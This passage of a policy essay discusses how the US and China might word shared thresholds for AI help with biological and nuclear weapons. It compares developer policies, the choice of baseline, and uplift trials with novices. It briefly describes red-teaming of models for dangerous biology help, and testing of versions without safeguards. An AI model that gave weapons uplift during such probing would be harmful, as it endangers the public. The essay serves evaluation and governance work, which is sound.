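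Allison and Herzog built a simple mathematical model of a race between hiding and detection. Detection starts well ahead, with a score of 50 against 20 for the technologies that help a state build a bomb in secret. These technologies, which include AI and 3D printing, improve along an S-shaped curve, while detection improves in occasional jumps, as it has done after past crises. The model assumes that each of the ten countries has a 0.5% chance per year of starting a secret programme, which makes the yearly chance that at least one of them starts about 5%. Allison and Herzog use it to calculate the chance that at least one programme escapes detection within ten years.

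If the technologies for hiding double in power about every three years, the chance is 16%. It rises to 23% if they double every 25 months and to 33% if they double every seven months. A large, early investment in detection cuts the chance almost to zero in the slowest case and to 12% in the middle case, but only to 32% in the fastest. Allison and Herzog also ran a version in which more countries try once detection has fallen far behind. The chance in the fastest case then reaches 76%, or 59% with the extra investment.

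These percentages are not reliable forecasts, because the starting scores are plausible guesses and the calculation deliberately leaves out alliances, regional rivalries and domestic politics, which strongly affect whether a country wants a bomb. Allison and Herzog present it as a way to structure the analysis. The more useful result is that better detection works well if AI progresses slowly but poorly if it progresses very fast. In the fast case, they favour limits on the technology itself, such as controls on models' trained parameters, along with efforts to reduce countries' reasons for wanting a bomb.

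They also answer the objection that states often struggle to absorb complicated technology. They say commercial AI is so widespread that most states probably already have people who can use it well. This is plausible, though using a chatbot well is very different from running a weapons programme. If they are even partly right, a nuclear threshold based only on novices would leave out the users AI might help most.

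### Uplift compared with what?

The size of any uplift depends on the baseline, meaning the tools the person would otherwise have. In May 2025, OpenAI's baseline was the tools available in 2021, Anthropic's was the online resources of 2023, and Amazon's was whatever research and tools were publicly available at the time. The same model could therefore cross one company's threshold and not another's, even if all three ran identical tests.

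Suppose that the threshold is an uplift of 15 percentage points, and that 20% of novices can finish a harmless laboratory exercise with a search engine and textbooks. With the help of three successive models, the figure rises to 30%, then 38%, then 46%. Compared with the search engine and textbooks, the uplifts are 10, 18 and 26 points, so the second model crosses the threshold. But if testers compare each model with the one before, the uplifts are 10, 8 and 8 points, so no model crosses it even though the success rate has more than doubled.

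The Frontier Model Forum calls this problem a "shifting goalpost". A fixed baseline year avoids it, but the forum warns that such a baseline may become too inflexible as the wider risks change. It will also become hard to test against, because in a few years researchers will struggle to find volunteers who work the way people did in 2021.

A moving baseline makes sense for a company deciding whether to release a model. If anyone can already download an equally capable open-weight model, holding the new one back achieves little. But the first developer to release a model that capable loosens the rule for everyone else. An American company could cite a Chinese open-weight model to show that its own added no danger, and a Chinese company could later cite the American one, so the total danger would grow even though each release looked harmless.

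Open-weight models also need stricter treatment when they are the models being tested. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor users and refuse requests, but it loses this control once people can download the model and train it further. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore argues that an open-weight model should count as crossing the same threshold at a lower level of ability. Testers should judge it by what a well-resourced user could get it to do.

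The right baseline depends on the user, too. A novice has search engines, textbooks and older models, while a specialist also has colleagues and professional software. A state programme has its own scientists and perhaps secret records of past work. Outsiders cannot know what it could do without AI, so even if they can show that a model is very capable, they cannot reliably measure how much it adds to the programme.

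In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) advise developers to distinguish minimal from substantial increases in risk by comparing them with appropriate base cases, and to leave a margin of safety. In an agreement between rivals, a fixed baseline should determine whether the duty applies. Comparing the model with those already available could then help officials choose a response, since restricting one model does less good when similar ones are available. The agreement should list the tools in each baseline, because China blocks many foreign websites and the two sides may otherwise assume different search engines.

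### How far the experts agree

In February 2025, the research institute RAND and NTI held a workshop on AI and biology alongside the Paris AI summit. About 25 experts filled in questionnaires beforehand and spent one of three sessions on risk thresholds. RAND's *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants strongly supported if-then frameworks with concrete triggers. They wanted specific, measurable indicators instead of broad scenarios, and thought such indicators could work even when nobody can calculate the full risk.

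This is encouraging because experts could agree on what a developer should do if its model reached a certain level, even if they never agree on the probability of a biological attack. But they had not agreed on the level. NTI says participants stressed that it was important for technical experts to agree on red lines and then win political support for them. The participants came from advanced industrial economies, so the Chinese government may not share their view.

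The more than 50 experts at the Federation of American Scientists' biology roundtable in Washington in June 2025 broadly agreed that AI was changing biological risks but disagreed about how much. Some thought that design tools could shorten the path to dangerous results, while others said that tacit skills and unpredictable experiments make any general claim about uplift hard to defend. In a paper for the meeting, Oliver Stephenson wrote that researchers still debate the nature of the risks and the appropriate thresholds. One participant observed that the research shaping policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and used models created in 2022. By the time experts agree about the evidence, it could easily no longer describe the models in use.

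The participants also warned policymakers against copying a one-size-fits-all approach from older controls on weapons of mass destruction. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the more than 60 people at its nuclear roundtable in February 2026 similarly found that debate becomes unproductive when people treat all such weapons as interchangeable. They preferred targeted red lines and doubted that anyone could build a complete AI equivalent of the nuclear nonproliferation system.

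Their discussion was mostly about AI inside existing nuclear forces. They listed eight ways it might be used there, from maintenance to launch decisions, and none concerned a newcomer trying to get a bomb. They also thought using AI in weapons research might be less risky than using it to advise on decisions, whereas Shaw and colleagues worry that AI could help nuclear-armed states design better warheads. Experts have done less groundwork for a nuclear misuse threshold than for a biological one, which is a reason to expect the nuclear text to take longer.

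### Where rivals could start

The case for a shared limit, and the chance of observing whether the other side respects it, vary with the weapon and the user:

| User | Biological weapon | Nuclear weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | **Shared interest:** strong. **Observable:** partly, by testing models open to the public. | **Shared interest:** strong. **Observable:** partly, in the same way. |
| Trained specialist outside government | **Shared interest:** strong, though limits could also hamper medical research. **Observable:** partly, but outsiders may not have access to specialised tools. | **Shared interest:** strong. **Observable:** partly, by testing models open to the public. |
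| State programme | **Shared interest:** weak when the limit applies to the rivals themselves. **Observable:** hardly at all. | **Shared interest:** moderate for countries without the bomb, weak for the rivals' own arsenals. **Observable:** AI help hardly at all, production of material often. |

Misuse by people outside government is the easiest place to start, as the American and Chinese essays published by Brookings also suggest. A limit on what AI does for terrorists would not require the United States or China to give up a weapon of its own. It would also be somewhat easier to check, because terrorists mostly have to use models they can buy or download, which foreign testers can often get too. Terrorists would have to steal any model that a company keeps in-house.

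Chinese and American institutions have already endorsed something close to this. In May 2024, a dialogue run by INHR, a group in Geneva, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, set up a working group on AI and biology. Fifteen organisations, including Tianjin University's biosafety centre, a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, endorsed the resulting text, INHR/CNAS's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks*. The text calls for safety programmes based on capability thresholds, with priority for harms that could have a global impact. It also recommends that governments share information about threats from AI and biology to support cooperation against terrorism. The recommendations do not bind any government, and CNAS does not endorse texts as a matter of policy.

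Starting here leaves out a lot, including the advanced countries that concern Allison and Herzog, any secret biological programme, and the models governments build for their own use. A state could also pass help to a group it supports, and outsiders might not be able to tell where it came from. Rivals would need other ways to deal with state programmes, where intentions matter as much as ability.

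A first agreement should cover biological misuse by anyone outside government, including trained specialists. If it covered only novices, a model could help an extremist with a biology degree without crossing the threshold. A nuclear agreement could follow separately and rely more on existing controls on nuclear material. Both agreements should say that they do not permit anything the Biological Weapons Convention or the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids, so that no government can treat the omission of state programmes as permission.

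## Writing the threshold

A drafting group that has agreed to start with biological misuse by people outside government still has to word the threshold so that American and Chinese laboratories would apply it in the same way. It can borrow from existing texts. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve AI developers, none of them Chinese. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, published a framework in July 2025. The EU and California also have relevant rules.

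These texts differ mostly in details that a quick reader would miss. Five questions about each text make the differences easier to find: who gets the help, what they would otherwise have used, what kind of help it is, how much harm could result, and what the developer must then do.

### The texts in use

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, has two thresholds for weapons. The lower one still concerns significant help to people with basic technical training. A model reaches the higher one if it can replace the scarce experts whom most groups need to develop new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic describes the higher threshold in unusual detail. It has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading universities. Without the model, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-class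 specialists.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's own policy from April 2025, has two levels, High and Critical. A model is High if it gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can do all the work on a biological threat without people. The same two levels appear as tiers 2 and 3 in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU.

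According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company was still applying the Preparedness Framework on 1 September 2026, when it judged a model Critical for the first time, for its skill at cyberattacks. Two weeks earlier, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework, so the wording of both levels may change.

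Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025), a model reaches the level for weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale.

The legal texts leave much of the drafting to companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they try to prevent public safety risks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Developers choose their own capability thresholds, but the law defines the catastrophic risks those thresholds must address. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, similarly asks signatories to define measurable risk tiers based on what their models can do.

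| Text | User | Comparison | Help | Harm | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lower | People with basic technical training | Not stated | Significant help to make or obtain a known type of weapon and deploy it | Serious potential for catastrophic damage | Keep at least the current protections |
| Anthropic, higher | Well-funded team with recent PhDs | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 | Replacing scarce experts in developing a new weapon | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Extend the protections to more uses and advise policymakers |
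| OpenAI, High | Novices with basic relevant training | Unlimited use of the tools of 2021 | Meaningful help that enables them to create a known threat | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost | No release until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | Not stated | Enabling a new threat, or doing all the work | As for High | Safeguards during development too |
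| Google DeepMind | People with low to medium resources | Reference scenarios | Uplift of no stated size | Extra expected harm on a severe scale | Safety case before general release |
| California's SB 53 | Anyone | Public information from sources other than general-purpose AI models | Expert-level help that materially contributes to the harm | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
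| EU Code of Practice | Malicious people of any skill | Not stated | Significantly lowering barriers or increasing the possible impact | No figure for weapons | Define risk tiers and withhold a model whose risk is unacceptable |

The Shanghai framework builds each threshold from a scenario that specifies where people use the model, who poses the threat and which ability makes the harm possible. It therefore does not fit neatly into one row. Crossing a yellow line is an early warning, and the model then needs stronger precautions and a controlled release. If a model crosses a red line, the developer should suspend development or release. When the laboratory tested recent models in 2025, it found none over a red line, but it could not rule out that most were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks.

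### Gaps in the comparison, the harm and the duty

OpenAI's High level gives a clear baseline, which is the tools available in 2021. Anthropic gives a baseline only for its higher threshold, so a reader of the lower one cannot tell whether "significantly help" is relative to a library, a search engine or last year's chatbot.

California's SB 53 includes a clause that stops the baseline from drifting. The law does not count risks from information that people can already get in much the same form, but only if it is available from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore cannot excuse its own model by pointing to a rival's. The clause is well worth copying, though it has two weaknesses. It covers information, whereas much of a model's help may consist of answering follow-up questions and spotting mistakes. It will also become harder to apply as AI-written text fills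 the internet.

The texts differ even more on harm. OpenAI's policy covers thousands of deaths or grave injuries, while its legal framework uses the Californian figure of 50 deaths. The company acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. Its summary of the Californian figure mentions only deaths, although the statute also counts serious injuries. An attack that killed ten people and badly injured 200 would therefore meet the statute's figure but not OpenAI's summary of it. The omission may have no practical effect, because OpenAI presents the figure as one example of severe harm, but it shows how easily a definition changes when someone restates it. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its ordinary sense and deals with legal definitions in separate documents.

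A negotiator should examine the duties especially closely. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. Anthropic promises less itself than it recommends for the industry. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company will keep its current protections, which include filters, access controls and security measures, whatever its competitors do. Anthropic also thinks every frontier developer should make a strong argument that its model will not make catastrophic misuse significantly more likely. But it does not commit to meeting that standard unconditionally, arguing that if one company paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

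Governments will recognise this reasoning, since each also fears being the only one to hold back. But it weakens a voluntary threshold, because the duty becomes conditional just when competition is strongest. SB 53 has a different weakness. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law doesn't require developers to mitigate the risks they find. They must follow the plans they publish, but those plans could be weak.

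### Where the nuclear threshold went

OpenAI and Anthropic used to put chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats in a single category, OpenAI in its 2023 framework and Anthropic in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). The weapons thresholds in Anthropic's current policy name only chemical and biological weapons, but the company covers nuclear and radiological threats in the separate framework it published to comply with SB 53.

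None of the thresholds in the table is for nuclear weapons alone. OpenAI's legal framework still uses the heading "CBRN", but the only weapons its tiers name are biological and chemical. The company explains that much of the knowledge needed for a working nuclear weapon is classified, so nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. The Shanghai laboratory's 2025 tests likewise covered biological and chemical risks and had no nuclear category. Google DeepMind, SB 53 and the EU Code put all four CBRN weapon types in one category.

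A single CBRN category suits a legislature, which wants to leave nothing out. It is less useful in an agreement between rivals, because a company could report that its model was below the threshold after testing mainly for biological misuse. OpenAI's explanation also suggests that governments would have to write a separate nuclear text, because they hold the classified knowledge. The American and Chinese governments will not show that knowledge to each other, but they could agree on a public sentence about the help a model gives to people outside government. Each government's weapons laboratories could then apply it to that country's models. Both would be testing for the same thing, though neither would learn much about the other's tests.

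### What hangs on an adverb

Most of these texts depend on a word of degree. Anthropic uses "significantly", OpenAI "meaningful" and California "materially", and none of them gives a number. A critic objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI's High level could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. If a million people had the basic training, that range would run from a hundred potential attackers to a million.

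In ordinary English, help is meaningful if it makes a noticeable difference and substantial if the difference is large. If a model raised the share of novices who finished a harmless exercise from 20% to 26%, many people would call the help meaningful, but few would call it substantial. Companies use these words less carefully. Anthropic describes the lower threshold as the ability to "significantly help" people with basic training in its policy, but describes the same threshold as the ability to "meaningfully help" them in its report on the model Claude Mythos 5.1.

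The company probably did not intend a change. But a lawyer who finds two different words in an agreement between governments will usually argue that they have different meanings. Translation could also leave the American and Chinese texts with different thresholds without either side noticing. One common Chinese rendering of "substantial", *shízhìxìng*, is closer to "substantive", which can describe help that is real but fairly small.

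A threshold's wording can also decide the outcome when nobody disputes the finding. In its report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that without safeguards the model could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. It still placed the model below its higher threshold because that threshold concerns whether a model can replace scarce experts, and a model may help a team a great deal without replacing them. Anthropic said this judgement was much less clear than those it had made for previous models.

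The result might have been different a year earlier. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could "substantially uplift" moderately resourced state weapons programmes. Mythos 5 would have been a strong candidate for crossing it, although a well-resourced attacker is not necessarily a state programme. The company rewrote its policy in February 2026 and revised the higher threshold again in May, to match the danger it had in mind more closely. This is a sensible reason, and "replace an expert" is easier to picture than "substantially uplift". But outsiders comparing the versions cannot easily tell whether a company has clarified its threshold or relaxed it.

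Anthropic added protections against both kinds of weapon anyway. The LessWrong post *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues from this that companies make many of their real decisions before a model clearly crosses a threshold. It proposes intermediate warning levels based on how far a model reduces the obstacles an attacker faces. The yellow lines in the Shanghai framework serve a similar purpose, as would the early-warning thresholds that Chinese and Western scientists proposed in Venice. Defining a warning level would still involve the argument over adverbs, but that argument would be less bitter because a developer has less to lose from a warning than from a ban on release.

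### One finding, two answers

Suppose a laboratory tests a new model on 200 volunteers with science degrees. They try two harmless exercises, one standing in for making a weapon and the other for deploying it. Half the volunteers use tools available in 2021, and the other half use those tools and the model. With the old tools alone, 20 out of 100 complete the making exercise and 5 complete both. With the model, 45 complete the making exercise and 6 complete both.

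The uplift is 25 percentage points for making the weapon and one point for the whole project. OpenAI's High level applies if the model enables novices to create a known threat. The 25-point uplift would probably be enough, so OpenAI could not release the model without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's lower threshold, read literally, applies if the model significantly helps people to make or obtain a weapon and deploy it. One extra success among 100 volunteers could easily be luck, so the model would stay below this threshold.

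Conversely, a model that helped novices obtain and deploy an existing weapon, but not make one, could cross Anthropic's threshold and not OpenAI's. Anthropic counts help with obtaining a weapon, whereas OpenAI's wording covers only creating one.

In practice, both companies look at other evidence and would probably take precautions in either case. OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. But suppose the two companies were in rival countries, and one reported the model as above the threshold while the other reported it as below. Both reports would be true, and each government would have some reason to suspect the other side of lying.

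### What experts want a threshold to look like

The fullest evidence of what experts want comes from a survey by Schuett and colleagues, who work at Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD. They invited 268 members of the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 other AI researchers. Of these 379 people, 166 took part and rated statements on a scale from −2 to 2, though not all answered every question. A separate public consultation drew 45 participants.

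The experts surveyed gave almost equal support to capability thresholds (an average of 1.13), risk thresholds (1.07) and red lines (1.01). Risk thresholds set a limit on the probability and severity of harm. Support for compute thresholds averaged only 0.28, and no statement in the survey caused more disagreement than the one about having them. The experts also wanted several types of threshold with different purposes (1.13), so an agreement on capability would not have to replace other kinds of limit.

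Respondents were less sure that thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers. The idea got only moderate support (0.62), and almost a third neither agreed nor disagreed. This is slightly at odds with their strong wish for thresholds that outsiders can verify. The two views are compatible if a threshold is a clear yes-or-no test, such as whether a team can finish a task without a specialist, but much harder to reconcile if it depends on an undefined term like "significantly".

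The experts also agreed that capability thresholds should be based on threat models, which are accounts of how particular people could cause particular harm (1.05). They agreed at least as strongly that the lack of accepted threat models makes thresholds hard to set (1.06), so the basis they prefer is partly missing. They gave less support to basing thresholds on studies of human uplift (0.61). Schuett and colleagues caution that they never asked whether thresholds are a good idea, and that their questions may have implied that they are. The experts also answered before any of the texts in the table reached its present form.

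A year later, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed similar problems at the Athens Roundtable, held in London. They included staff from AI companies and national AI safety institutes. According to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, they considered whether red lines were clearly defined, measurable and politically feasible. The ideas it reports had notable support but not full consensus.

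Definitions caused the most trouble outside the field of weapons. Participants struggled to define "material" manipulation of people by AI, and several feared that the industry's demand for quantifiable evidence would prevent anyone from ever acting. They thought any limit on AI systems that improve themselves would look arbitrary because the process is continuous. Uplift is also continuous, with no significant change between 14 and 15 percentage points.

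Participants were more hopeful about weapons, because treaties already forbid a good deal. Several wanted to base AI red lines on the BWC, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the NPT, and to have courts apply the existing bans to AI, instead of negotiating a new and possibly weaker treaty. This could quickly give red lines authority, but it would not produce a capability threshold. The BWC's ban depends on what a biological agent is for, whereas a threshold has to describe what a model can do, regardless of who uses it or why.

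The red line participants discussed for weapons would forbid AI systems from giving information that can assist malicious people in developing them. This avoids the problem of adverbs, but ordinary chemistry lessons can assist a malicious person, so nobody could apply it literally. Participants also called for groups of experts to turn specialist knowledge of weapons into vocabulary that AI developers can use. This would probably be more useful than a red line to someone drafting a threshold.

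### The price of precision

A precise threshold lets an outsider look at the evidence and reach the same answer as the developer. Its most serious drawback is disclosure, because a detailed list of the abilities that worry weapons experts would also show an attacker which obstacles matter most. In 2025 Anthropic kept a list of specific CBRN abilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards, but shared it only with selected organisations such as the AI Safety Institute and the Frontier Model Forum, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). Withholding the list from the public was responsible, but without it the public could not apply the published threshold.

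Precise wording also goes out of date. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, because fixed tests could miss new dangers or be stricter than necessary. Its best tests were also changing too often for the board to approve each one. It has since stopped listing the exact safeguards that future models will need, because it found such lists too rigid. Developers now have to argue that their models are safe, in whatever way suits the evidence. Anthropic admits that one developer's idea of a good argument may be very different from another's.

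Developers could also game a threshold. A developer that knows the limit is 15 points has a reason to stop testing at 14. The surveyed experts agreed that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people aim at it (1.20), and agreed even more strongly that conflicts of interest can affect how thresholds are set (1.54).

Vague wording avoids most of these drawbacks and is much easier to sign. The scientists in Beijing could agree on a red line against "substantially" increasing anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, and the governments that signed the Seoul statement accepted the phrase "meaningfully assist", because neither text required them to say how much help that was. A vague text can also cover dangers its drafters did not foresee. But the argument about its meaning returns when a powerful model appears, and by then everyone knows whose model it is, so the two sides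 will be arguing about whether one country's company may sell its product. It is much easier to agree on a number before anyone knows which side it will hurt first.

Anthropic's experience with another threshold supports settling the details early. Its threshold for AI that automates AI research includes a figure, a doubling of the rate of progress. Soon after the company published this in February 2026, readers noticed that it could mean twice as much progress in AI or twice as much output per researcher. Anthropic clarified it in April. In July it changed the text again to cover the possibility that AI was speeding up research while other factors slowed it down. The figure gave readers something definite to question. With a vaguer threshold, the same disagreements would have stayed hidden until a model was close to crossing it.

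The drafters of an international threshold could define the user, the comparison, the harm and the duty exactly in the public text, because exact definitions of these reveal nothing about how to make a weapon. Only the kind of help the AI gives is sensitive, so the text could describe it in general terms and leave the details to a restricted annex.

A threshold for novices might read as follows. People with a science degree attempt agreed, harmless exercises that stand in for making and deploying a biological weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. One group uses the model with the tools its users could realistically connect to it, and a comparison group uses only the tools listed in the agreement. The model reaches the threshold if the share of people who complete the exercises for either making or deploying the weapon is at least 15 percentage points higher in the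 first group. The developer must then withhold the model from the public until it has shown that its safeguards work.

The figure of 15 is a placeholder, and any number would be somewhat arbitrary, as speed limits are. The model in the earlier example would cross this threshold no matter which company built it. The threshold would need a separate sentence for trained specialists, because there are too few of them for large trials and they would find the novices' exercises easy. Anthropic's idea of a model replacing a scarce expert would suit them better. A panel would judge whether a team could now do without such an expert.

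The United States and China would find the restricted annex the hardest part to agree on. It would contain the exercises, and each government might refuse to show the other what its experts had chosen. Because the exercises are harmless, the two sides could ask specialists from a third country to design them and keep their own knowledge of weapons out of the annex.

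## Judging whether a model has reached the threshold

Once negotiators agree on a threshold, someone still has to decide whether a particular model has reached it, and the evidence is rarely clear. For biological weapons, testers mostly use harmless stand-ins, because a realistic study could teach its participants something dangerous and might break national security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention. They then have to estimate how much a model would help with a weapon from how much it helps with the stand-in.

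### What each kind of evidence can show

The cheapest tests to run are knowledge tests, which compare a model's score on a fixed set of questions with the scores of human specialists. Laboratories in rival countries can run the same test and should get almost the same score. But Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that frontier models already outperform experts on tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. A novice may still get little help from such a model, because experts write the test questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer. Knowledge tests are therefore more useful for identifying models below the threshold than for showing that a strong model is dangerous.

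Even concluding that a weak model is below the threshold takes some care, because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal can look like a lack of ability. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 for its September 2026 report, it ran several of the tests on an earlier version without these safeguards. That version still refused occasionally, though Anthropic did not think this affected its conclusions.

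Expert probing, often called red teaming, can find problems that a fixed list of questions misses. Specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and rate what they get. But the rating depends heavily on the specialist. Anthropic's experts used a scale from 0 to 4, on which 4 meant rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Two of the chemistry experts found Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0, and without that third expert the chemistry results would have looked much more alarming. The biology experts' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet given any of the company's models a 4.

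Controlled studies compare groups of people, usually on a planning task. In one of Anthropic's exercises, five biologists with PhDs each worked on a defensive problem with someone skilled at using AI. Two of the biologists were specialists in the relevant field and three were generalists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team's plans apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. This result is directly relevant to the company's higher threshold, which concerns whether a model can replace scarce experts. But every team had the model, so the exercise could not measure how much the model contributed.

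Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the AI model. Such opinions are weak evidence. In a trial by Hong and colleagues, participants without access to AI models became more convinced over time that models would have helped them, while those with access became less convinced.

Laboratory trials come closest to testing whether a model has reached the threshold, because participants must do the physical work. But they are slow and expensive, and their results can be hard to interpret, as the largest public trial shows.

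### A trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues ran their trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Random assignment makes the two groups similar at the start, so a large difference at the end probably comes from the models.

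The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five harmless laboratory tasks. The staff who assessed their results did not know who had used AI. The researchers decided in advance that their main measure would be the share of people who completed all three core tasks.

Very few of the novices succeeded, only four of the 77 with AI models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, meaning chance could easily have produced it. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are roughly consistent with anything from AI models cutting novices' success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by more than two and a half.

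Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. On one core task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Among participants who kept up their attendance, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%. This difference was significant, but it is a little less trustworthy because people who drop out may differ between the groups. People with AI also finished this task about six days sooner. When the researchers split four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

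Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the trial's tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that it helped at all. They chose this analysis after finding that few people had completed the tasks, so it is more tentative than their main result. Still, it seems fairer to conclude that AI probably gave a modest benefit than that it gave none.

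The trial was too small for its purpose. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Such a trial would usually find no significant difference even if the models doubled a novice's odds.

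### Why it does not settle the matter for late 2026

The participants used the best models of mid-2025. Companies released two newer ones before the trial finished, and the paper came out in February 2026, six months after the last session. Anthropic alone has released several stronger models since. The models in the trial often gave wrong technical details on one of the core tasks, so a model that made fewer such mistakes might help more people complete it.

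Users may also have changed. The participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to it never uploaded a picture to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show what careful laboratory work looks like. Novices who are used to AI, or who have tools that connect it to specialised software, could do better. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

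Success was probably easier in the trial than it would be in reality, because the researchers provided an equipped laboratory and all the materials, and participants did not have to join the tasks into one project. Both groups had this help, so it does not show whether the difference between them would be larger or smaller outside the trial.

The result is therefore much more informative about mid-2025 models than about a model released in November 2026. Its more lasting lesson is that a model can outscore experts on written tests while giving novices only modest help in the lab, so a developer that reports only test scores could be overstating the danger. Citing this trial to clear a new model, however, means relying on evidence from older ones.

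### Who has to prove what

Suppose two governments had set the threshold at a doubling of novices' success rate, and this trial was the only evidence. The interval for the main result runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes a doubling.

If a regulator must prove danger before restricting a model, the whole interval has to lie above two. It starts at 0.24, so the developer may release the model. The developer must take precautions if it has to rule danger out, because the interval would then have to lie entirely below two and it ends at 2.62. The combined estimate, from 0.74 to 2.62, leads to the same two decisions. Two governments could therefore read the same data correctly and in good faith, yet one would report a safe model and the other a model over the threshold.

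If the threshold were a tripling of the success rate, both rules would place the models below it, because the interval ends below three. The models would also fall below a threshold of 15 percentage points, the placeholder figure used earlier. When only 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, an increase of 15 points would more than triple their success rate. The top of the interval corresponds to a success rate of roughly 17%, an uplift of about 11 points. A threshold in percentage points can therefore miss a model that doubles the number of people able to do something dangerous, if very few could do it before. Negotiators could avoid this by using both measures and applying whichever is stricter.

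The burden of proof also affects how well developers test. If someone else must prove danger, a developer can run a trial with 20 novices, see at most one succeed in each group, with the model and without it, and truthfully report no significant difference. If the developer must rule out danger, a small trial won't free it from precautions, so it has a reason to run a larger one. Rivals also have a practical reason to put the burden on developers in an agreement. Washington could hardly prove that a model inside a Chinese company was dangerous, since the company would hold nearly all the evidence.

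Ruling danger out takes a large trial, though. If 6.6% of novices succeeded with or without the model, a trial would need roughly 460 people in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling of that rate, about six times as many as Hong and colleagues had. The developer would probably have replaced the model by the time the trial was finished. A strict rule could therefore put every strong new model over the threshold, whatever it can do.

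Unnecessary precautions also harm people who use the models for legitimate work. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the biology blocks on its public model Claude Fable 5 by about 85% because they were stopping too many harmless requests. Anthropic still barred dual-use work in fields such as virology. Presuming that a model is dangerous is easier to defend if the developer can later loosen its safeguards without having to prove that the model was harmless all along.

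A reasonable rule would specify a level of uplift, a degree of confidence and a minimum trial size. It would treat a model as over the threshold until the developer had run a trial of at least that size and shown, with that confidence, that the model does not provide that much uplift. The required confidence might sensibly be lower than 95%, since researchers adopted that convention for scientific claims rather than for decisions about weapons.

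### How companies have decided

Companies have mostly chosen precaution at their lower thresholds, which concern help for people with basic training. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards in May 2025 because its tests could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold then in force. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic was not certain the model posed a severe risk but had not ruled it out.

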